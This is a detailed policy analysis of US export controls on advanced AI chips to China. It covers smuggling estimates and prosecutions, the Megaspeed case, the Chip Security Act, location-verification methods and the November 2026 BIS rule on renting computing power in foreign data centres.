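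The 880,000 approved chips had at least the processing power of 880,000 H100s, while Huawei's planned output for 2026 equalled about 630,000 H100s. Delivering all the approved chips would have more than doubled the computing power Chinese developers could get from Huawei alone that year. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, argues that even limited sales help China's military and its AI industry by filling a gap in quality. A few thousand chips could help one developer, but they would barely change China's total computing power.

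Over a longer period, sales might still hurt Huawei by keeping programmers on Nvidia's software. To measure this, researchers would need to know which chips Chinese developers use for their main training runs, and whether developers who receive H200s cancel Ascend orders or buy both. The April bill would require officials to assess whether China would cut back its own chip programme if it had access to American chips. Because the temporary ban would be in force during the assessment, officials would have to rely mostly on evidence from earlier sales.

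Prices would give a quicker indication. If Ascend prices fell and delivery times shortened after a large shipment of H200s, that would be a sign that American chips were taking Huawei's customers. But prices for Chinese AI chips rose sharply in the late summer of 2026, as the first H200s were arriving. Too few H200s had arrived to affect the market much, and memory costs were rising, but the increase suggests that Huawei could have sold every chip it made even with some American competition.

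## Smuggling, resale and location checks

BIS can refuse to license a Blackwell chip for Beijing, but a company can buy the same chip for a data centre in Malaysia and send it on to China. In 2025 Chinese buyers may have obtained about as much processing power from smuggled chips as from Huawei. Once a chip is abroad, its maker usually knows only what the buyer has said about it. Congress may soon require exporters to check where their chips are, and Nvidia has told some foreign customers to install software that reports the chips' location.

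### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and three times the processing power of all the H20s that China imported before those chips needed a licence. For 2025 alone, the estimate is 480,000 H100 equivalents, compared with forecasts of Huawei's output that year that ranged from under 160,000 to about 630,000.

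Epoch AI estimated its total in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100 equivalents went missing or went to China. Epoch AI lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, reaching an estimate of 530,000.

The estimated total depends most on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged H100 equivalents really reached China. The true total would be 1.3 million if investigators notice 10% of all smuggling, 520,000 if they notice a quarter, and about 160,000 if they notice 80%. Epoch AI's middle guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

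The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that buyers import without a dealer, it estimated a total of 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025.

The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but they share a few cases. Epoch AI also notes that averaging the two narrows the range, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

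Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst later put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100 equivalents. These figures only weakly support Epoch AI's estimate, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers from CNAS. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It considered these data unreliable, and two dealers could easily have advertised the same chips.

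Trade statistics are more independent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain this gap well. China does not ban the sale of these chips, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, but exporters have a strong reason to hide them from Malaysian customs. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. But countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and some of the servers may not have held AI chips.

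### The prosecutions

In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with sending 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group bought the chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which, despite its name, had never sold any property. Investigators stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 separate H200s. The 400 A100s that got through had about as much processing power as 126 H100s.

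A month later the government announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a larger case. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of these chips as having reached China.

The March 2026 indictment involves far more hardware. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Justice Department did not name the company, but Epoch AI identifies it as Supermicro. All three are presumed innocent.

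The $2.5 billion often cited as the size of this smuggling case is what a company in Southeast Asia spent on the servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. Prosecutors say most of the company's purchases ended up there, so Epoch AI assumes the total diverted was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

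Prosecutors say the defendants deceived the server maker's compliance staff with false records and a warehouse of decoys, and later prepared some of the same decoys for Commerce Department inspectors. The compliance staff had relied on documents from people who wanted the sale to go through. The defendants knew the inspectors were coming and had time to get ready.

Supermicro and Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose case is still open, account for about 90% of the processing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. If that is typical of smuggling as a whole, BIS would do better to examine a few very large buyers closely than to pursue hundreds of small dealers. But large schemes attract more attention from journalists and investigators, so small ones probably make up more of all smuggling than they do of the list.

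### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. It soon bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports Bloomberg's calculation that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025.

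Megaspeed could generally rent these chips to Chinese companies without breaking US law, but it needed a licence to send them to China. Investigators therefore needed to know whether the chips were still in Southeast Asia. When American officials visited a Malaysian data centre in September 2024, they found some chips still in their boxes. They suspected the chips might be going to China but had no firm proof.

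Most of the public evidence comes from comparing two counts. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes), while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted but says the true number could be zero. Megaspeed might have had them in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not visited.

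Nvidia says it has found no evidence of diversion. Huang said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's GPUs and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If Nvidia has counted them all, it could settle much of the argument by publishing a list of serial numbers and sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to make an inventory.

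MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the government's own account of its investigation:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | It asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Its agents inspect Megaspeed with Singaporean officials; Nvidia stops selling to the company |
| Later in 2025 | The Justice Department takes over the criminal investigation |
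| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List |

According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported that Commerce handed over the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department's agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the government's mid-November statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

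Political pressure seems to have sped up the listing. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive raised national security concerns, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the listing. Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly complained that Commerce had not yet acted against Megaspeed. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

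The list also includes Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had lent money to a Megaspeed affiliate. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips and that it will fight the listing.

Companies now need a licence to send Megaspeed anything covered by US export controls, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that this would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and BIS had left out the designation that extends an Entity List entry to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever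 they are made. That seems right, so McGuire's objection would apply only to less advanced chips. Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its no-sell list 17 months earlier, so the BIS listing came too late to stop most of the purchases that worried investigators.

### BIS and its informants

BIS has a small budget for its job. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to license and police every kind of controlled export, which is less than half the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025. BIS is also short of licensing staff. CSIS recommends hiring more investigators and posting some of them to the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong, where local customs officials could help.

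The government says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office, and that penalties in export cases are 18 times what they were under Biden. A few very large fines could produce that increase in penalties, so it is weak evidence of how much smuggling BIS now catches.

Informants could make up for some of the missing staff, because a big smuggling operation needs warehouse workers, drivers and accountants who can see that something is wrong. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Under its terms, as Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes them:

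- an informant whose original information leads to a successful case receives 10% to 30% of the fines collected;
- BIS has 120 days to set up a secure website for reports;
- BIS must begin a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days;
- employers may not dismiss or harass an employee for lawfully reporting a violation.

An informant would receive $10 million to $30 million of a $100 million fine. This is a strong incentive to report a large American company, but a weak one to report a shell company that has no money left to pay a fine when investigators arrive. The ban on retaliation would also be hard to enforce for a technician in Malaysia whose employer has no business in the United States. The 60-day deadline could give BIS more investigations than it can handle unless Congress also gave it more staff.

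### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make exporters responsible for knowing where their chips are, and it is now likely to pass as part of the defence bill. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, after a House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, Asianet Newsable reports.

The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad, resold there or moved between foreign countries. In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the term includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). A periodic audit at the buyer's data centre would count, and so could a statement from the company or a signal from the chip.

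The Commerce Department would choose the verification method. It could require each chip to respond to a location check, or decide that an annual stocktaking was enough. The bill calls for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives officials a lot of discretion, and Eastland says the version in the defence bill still allows either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

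The deadlines have grown longer since 2025:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Officials finish studying stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
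| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | Within 2 years of the study | Within 2 years of the study | December 2030 |

The last step has also become optional, because the 2025 version said Commerce "shall" require suitable mechanisms and the later version says it "may". A chip exported in early 2027 could have no mechanism, and by 2030 it would be old. Commerce is free to act sooner. Rehman, who has no legal training, blames industry pressure for the delays and wants the public to push for faster action.

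The March version would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but would not require it to. That record would be close to the register that treaty supporters want, at least for American chips abroad.

### How a delay shows where a chip is

The most discussed location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each message has to go both ways:

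greatest possible distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres from the server. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to sign its answer. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so an inspector allowing for a radio link would set the limit at 600 kilometres.

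A server in Singapore could check chips in southern Malaysia this way. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there through fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds. A 4-millisecond reply rules out Hainan and everywhere beyond it. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out China, because the border is under 200 kilometres away. The operator has to put each server far enough from China that a reply within the time limit rules it out, or demand faster replies.

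CSIS reports critics' objection that an owner could fool location checks based on reply times by routing traffic through other networks or adding artificial delays. Both tricks lengthen the reply time, so they can make a chip look farther away but not closer. The objection is serious for any system that uses slow replies to work out exactly where a chip is, but it matters little for a check that only tests whether the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has copied the chip's key to another machine. Preventing such copying is a hardware security problem.

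A slow or missing reply doesn't prove that a chip has left the country. Network congestion can delay replies, and CSIS notes that many data centres block outside connections or have none, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A workable rule would therefore have to set a deadline for each chip to reply and require an inspector to look for any that miss it.

The check also shows a chip's location only at the moment it replies. Someone could ship the chip to China the next day, though it would fail every later check or stop replying. Location checks don't prevent a Chinese company from renting a chip that stays in Singapore and using it over the internet.

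Location checks look inexpensive compared with designing a leading AI chip, which costs more than $500 million. CSIS cites estimates of under $1 million for Nvidia to update its firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 trusted servers. Somebody would still have to build the server network and persuade the host countries to allow it, and companies would need staff to follow up on failed checks.

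### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can also check chips in person, without examining every one. If 2% of a company's chips are missing, the chance that 150 chips picked at random are all present is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. Inspectors who check a random sample of 150 therefore have about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

| Share of chips missing | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
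|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many chips a company has. A sample of 150 is about as likely to detect that 2% of the chips are missing from a stock of 100,000 as from a stock of 10,000, although that means 2,000 missing chips in the first case and 200 in the second. If Megaspeed really had lost 50,000 of its 136,000 GPUs, a random sample of ten would have had a 99% chance of including at least one missing GPU.

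The inspectors must draw the sample from the seller's delivery records, because a sample picked from the racks would include only chips that are present. They also need to confirm that each machine works and is the one on the list, since the decoys in the March 2026 case would have passed a quick look. A missing chip could be away for repair, so it is a reason to check more chips but not proof of smuggling.

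Giving notice makes the calculation much less reliable. With a few weeks' warning, an owner can prepare the site, as prosecutors say happened before the Commerce Department's visit in the March case. Regular timing has a similar effect, because an owner who knows that inspectors come every January can send chips away in February and have most of a year before anyone checks. If inspectors came at random, but still once a year on average, the chance of a visit in the three months after the chips left would be about 22%. Rehman's main complaint about the bill is that it provides for "periodic" audits but not surprise ones.

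Surprise visits are hard to arrange abroad, because American agents need the host government's cooperation. Nvidia could reserve the right to inspect customers' sites in its sales contracts. It has said it will inspect sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but has not described how it will enforce inspections or what happens to a customer who refuses.

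### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia staff, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Foster said the staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

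The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because the association was speaking for many companies about a rule that had not yet been written, while Nvidia's staff were talking about their own chips. The kind of tracking also matters. Critics told CSIS that a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years, which would have made the original six-month deadline impossible. But a company can add software to chips it has already sold.

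On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had already required this of Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become official partners.

On each server, the customer installs a small program that reads data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program works with chips from the H100's generation onward, but that only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can prove their identity cryptographically. Nvidia has developed a way to estimate a chip's location from network delays, but has not said when customers must comply or how it will confirm locations during government audits.

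This is strong evidence against the claim that tracking is impossible, but it doesn't show that Nvidia's system would catch a determined smuggler. The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. A server reseller may not count as a neocloud. Nvidia also receives the data first and has a commercial interest in finding that its customers are honest, so BIS would need a way to check the results itself.

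### Hidden functions and wary buyers

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. It cited claims by American experts that the chips could be located or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. The Chip Security Act was already before Congress, so Chinese officials had a reason to ask what future chips would contain, even if nothing was hidden in the H20.

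Nvidia defends Fleet Intelligence as transparent. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that customers install the program themselves and can read its source code, and that it cannot switch off a chip. CSIS notes that the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act did not require a remote off switch either. But Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, verified before it could connect. If that became law, the Chinese regulator would have much more reason to worry about remote shutdown.

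Privacy is a more reasonable worry for ordinary buyers. Fleet Intelligence collects data on power use, memory traffic and how busy each chip is, and Nvidia could learn something about a customer's business from this. A delay check needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply. Congress could reassure buyers by limiting any compulsory system to collecting those two things.

CSIS supports its warning that tracking could drive buyers to other suppliers by citing the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American encryption device that gave the government access to users' keys. Foreign companies marketed alternatives, and American technology companies lost business. The comparison is a useful warning about secrecy and trust, but the Clipper chip would have let officials read private messages, whereas a location check reveals roughly where a machine is. Buyers of encryption also had far more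 alternatives than buyers of advanced AI chips have today.

Chinese companies do not seem to have been put off, since they placed their large H200 orders after their own regulator warned about the H20. CSIS suggests offering faster access to American chips to companies that volunteer for verification, which might make buyers elsewhere more willing to accept checks. That would help honest buyers and save BIS some work, but smugglers would not volunteer, so BIS would still need compulsory checks for large buyers it did not know well.

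## Data centres abroad and rented computing power

Location checks can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not who is using it. Chinese developers can rent Nvidia chips there over the internet, and for years US rules did little to prevent this. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Export law normally governs the movement of goods, and some lawyers doubt that BIS can use it to govern a service.

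### Why Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia

BIS long treated rented computing as outside its rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud company exports nothing because it sends its customer no hardware, software or technology.

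When BIS restricted chip sales to China, Chinese demand moved abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of American AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia became the main hub partly because Singapore, short of electricity, stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Industrial power in Malaysia costs at most half as much as in Singapore, according to ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто*, and the Malaysian government offers tax breaks.

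ByteDance expects its data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor to reach 960 megawatts by 2027. It can also rent computing power without owning or importing the chips. In one arrangement that ServerNews describes, a company linked to the Chinese server maker Inspur helps buy Nvidia hardware through a US-registered entity. The hardware goes to a data centre operator called Aolani, which rents the computing power to ByteDance.

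Renting became more important after the US restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. Alibaba and ByteDance then shifted more of their training to Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report cited by Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. DeepSeek was an exception, because it had bought enough Nvidia chips before the bans to keep training in China.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks some probably do. It suggests they prefer to rent in other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

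### How much computing power China rents

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies have computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100s in 2026, of which 1 million (about 22%) is rented remotely from foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The rest comes from Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips. The institute forecasts that the rented share will reach nearly a third by the end of 2027 (2.8 million of 8.8 million). This presumably assumes no tighter limits on renting, since the institute was calling for them when it made the forecast.

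ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) also puts the rented share at roughly a fifth. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips are, so they make up a third of the computing power suited to training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk estimates this rented capacity at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, nearly twice Huawei's planned output for 2026.

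These figures are uncertain because rental contracts are private and observers can't tell from outside who uses a data centre in Johor. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that renting supplied more than a third of China's total computing power, but it lowered the figure after building a new model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* leaves rented offshore capacity out of its Chinese totals.

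ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could have rented or smuggled those chips, so the finding doesn't show how much of the training took place abroad.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to limit overseas data centres in January 2025, days before it left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains. How easily a buyer could get chips then depended on its country:

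| Countries | Treatment under the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|
| Close partners, such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the UK | No national cap; companies based there could generally buy without a licence |
| Most others, including Malaysia, Singapore, Israel and Poland | National cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, about 50,000 H100s |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

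A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these small orders did not count towards the national caps. Approved data centre companies could go well beyond the caps. A company from a close partner country could put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. An approved middle-tier company could build up to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027.

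For certain sales to close partners, the rule also required buyers to promise not to pass the chips on outside that group, even by renting out access to them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The chip industry's association, SIA (2025), complained that the government had written the rule without formally consulting companies and had calibrated it poorly. SIA's members stood to lose sales, but other governments also had reason to object, because the middle tier included NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, which had done nothing to suggest they were helping China.

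In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally repealed it in November 2026. In the 18 months between, Malaysia had no national cap on American chips and no new control on renting them. The caps would probably have limited renting more reliably than any check on customers, because chips that never reach Malaysia can't be rented out there. But they would also have limited the chips available to Malaysian companies and universities.

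### What the November 2026 rule requires

The BIS rule that replaced it depends mainly on who uses the chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The requirement also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries and applies wherever the data centre is. The computing power can come from one site or from "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network.

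Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, and a year later rents 800 of them to a Chinese developer. Although the chips stay where they are, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, and the operator needs a licence for it. The operator would need one even if another company had imported the chips.

The rule requires sellers to obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including whether people or companies from China or another D:5 country own or control any of its customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the restricted use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A&O Shearman points out that the rule also covers a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company.

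Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts systems used only to rank or suggest products and content, such as the software that chooses videos for TikTok users. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, and the exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images or software.

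BIS separately requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. The National Law Review explains that BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with American investigators.

To use the exemption for buyers with US headquarters, suppliers must send BIS monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parents, and the product's name, TPP and quantity. An American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence if it rents more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance.

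### Was renting already illegal?

BIS claims that its rules have covered some of this renting since October 2023, when it began to require licences for chips exported "for an entity" based in China. It now says the requirement covers chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight notes that BIS wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

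The word "for" could plausibly have that meaning, since a company that sold chips to a Malaysian data centre built for ByteDance did, in a sense, export them for ByteDance. The older opinions about cloud computing concerned the rental service, not the earlier sale of the chips.

Penalties for past sales would still be hard to justify, because BIS had given companies so little reason to expect this reading. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought the law needed changing. The bill, which would extend export law to remote access, has not passed.

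BIS has a stronger case for regulating future sales and changes of use, since US export rules already treated a new end use within a foreign country as a transfer. Its case for the 90-day requirement looks weakest. If chips arrived legally and have served the same Chinese customer ever since, there is no new export and no change of use, and WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition a licence would lift. Operators that want to buy more American chips may comply anyway, for fear of losing access to them.

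### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold equals about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). Each can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose they achieve 40% of that:

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁵ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days

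| Task | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt a 70-billion-parameter model using 10 billion tokens of text | 4 × 10²¹ | 4 hours |
| Train a model like DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ | 386 days |
| Complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁷ | 106 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, could roughly halve these times. A customer just below the threshold could adapt existing models, run research experiments and serve many users, but could not train a leading model quickly enough to compete. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster with 2.7 times the processing power the threshold allows.

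The threshold is therefore low enough to cover any large training cluster, but it applies to all of a data centre's restricted customers together, so ten Chinese companies that each rented 100 H100s from the same operator would exceed it. An operator using newer B200 chips would reach it with 334 of them, or five of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, according to the National Law Review.

The threshold limits how many people a Chinese company can serve with an advanced model, and how many copies of the model can work on research at once. It does not stop the company from running the model, which may need only a few servers.

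### Ways around the rule

A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, giving it 7,500 in total without any provider needing a licence. That would work well for serving users, or for having a model attempt many problems during training, because the sites would need to exchange little data. Training a large model from scratch across ten sites would be much harder. If the developer's own software joined the sites, BIS could argue that they were linked, but each provider would see only its own part, so BIS would have to compare customer records from several providers to notice the link.

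Hidden ownership is another problem, because a provider in Jakarta has to rely mostly on company registers and on what the customer tells it. The required checks cover control as well as ownership. This makes them broader than the suspended rule on majority-owned subsidiaries, which does not cover control through board seats or management rights, as the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. BIS says the broader check is meant to catch companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary, as 7Road did with Megaspeed.

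Customers with no Chinese owners are even harder to screen. A Singaporean start-up could rent chips to train a model that it had secretly agreed to supply to a Chinese company, and accurate ownership records would not reveal the agreement. The provider might learn more from who pays the bills, where staff log in from and where the finished model goes.

The exemption for recommendation systems depends on what the chips are used for, which is hard to check from outside. The same H100s could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The rule forbids this by requiring that the system be "exclusively" for recommendations, but BIS would need workload records or inspections to detect a violation.

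The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because a chip in Virginia has not been exported. The Carnegie Endowment warns that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this point, but a clarification may not be enough, since the new control applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. BIS would probably need the Remote Access Security Act to require licences for renting chips located in the United States.

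Data centres with Huawei chips are largely outside American control, but Huawei has few chips to spare for other countries. Operators that already have enough Nvidia chips are likely to matter more in the next few years. BIS would have little immediate power over an operator with no American business, which could keep serving a Chinese customer without a licence until its hardware became outdated.

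All of this assumes that BIS refuses licences. It expects about a hundred extra applications a year, which it will review case by case, and it has published no list of factors for doing so. When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which suggests that the Commerce Department was not its main supporter. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule. If officials approved most applications, Chinese companies could keep renting as before, though BIS would know much more about what they rented.

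### Honest operators and host governments

Even an operator with no Chinese customers has to prove that it has none. A small Thai data centre may have to ask every customer about its owners, store the answers, and show them to a server dealer, who will pass them to BIS on request. Some customers will object to sharing this information with the dealer. BIS could reduce the burden by accepting a standard form, or by letting data centres report directly to the agency so that commercial details don't pass through potential competitors.

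The US government has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions, further licence requirements and a worse position in the US export control system. These threats give host governments a reason to cooperate, but those governments may resent enforcing another country's rule against their own investors.

A few days before BIS announced the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports. Officials could compare the two figures. A site with 10,000 H100s should use about 10 megawatts when busy, so officials would have reason to inspect one that claimed to have that many but used only 3 megawatts. Its chips might be idle, or they might have left the country. The figures would not show who was renting the chips, so Malaysia would also need customer records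 to help enforce the American rule.

### Checking the customers of American clouds

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Both would have had to record customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

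The proposal drew on an order Trump signed in January 2021 and one Biden signed in October 2023. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, the source of the AI reporting requirement. Commerce appears never to have finalised the proposal. In June 2026, CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) still called on the government to fix a lack of oversight of cloud computing. The article, first published in Issues in Science and Technology, says both administrations had proposed customer checks.

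| | Proposed customer checks, 2024 | November 2026 rule | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the checks | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Chip sellers and foreign data centres | Cloud companies, under rules that BIS would write |
| Data centres in the US | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Foreign-owned data centres abroad | Mostly not covered | Covered | Covered |
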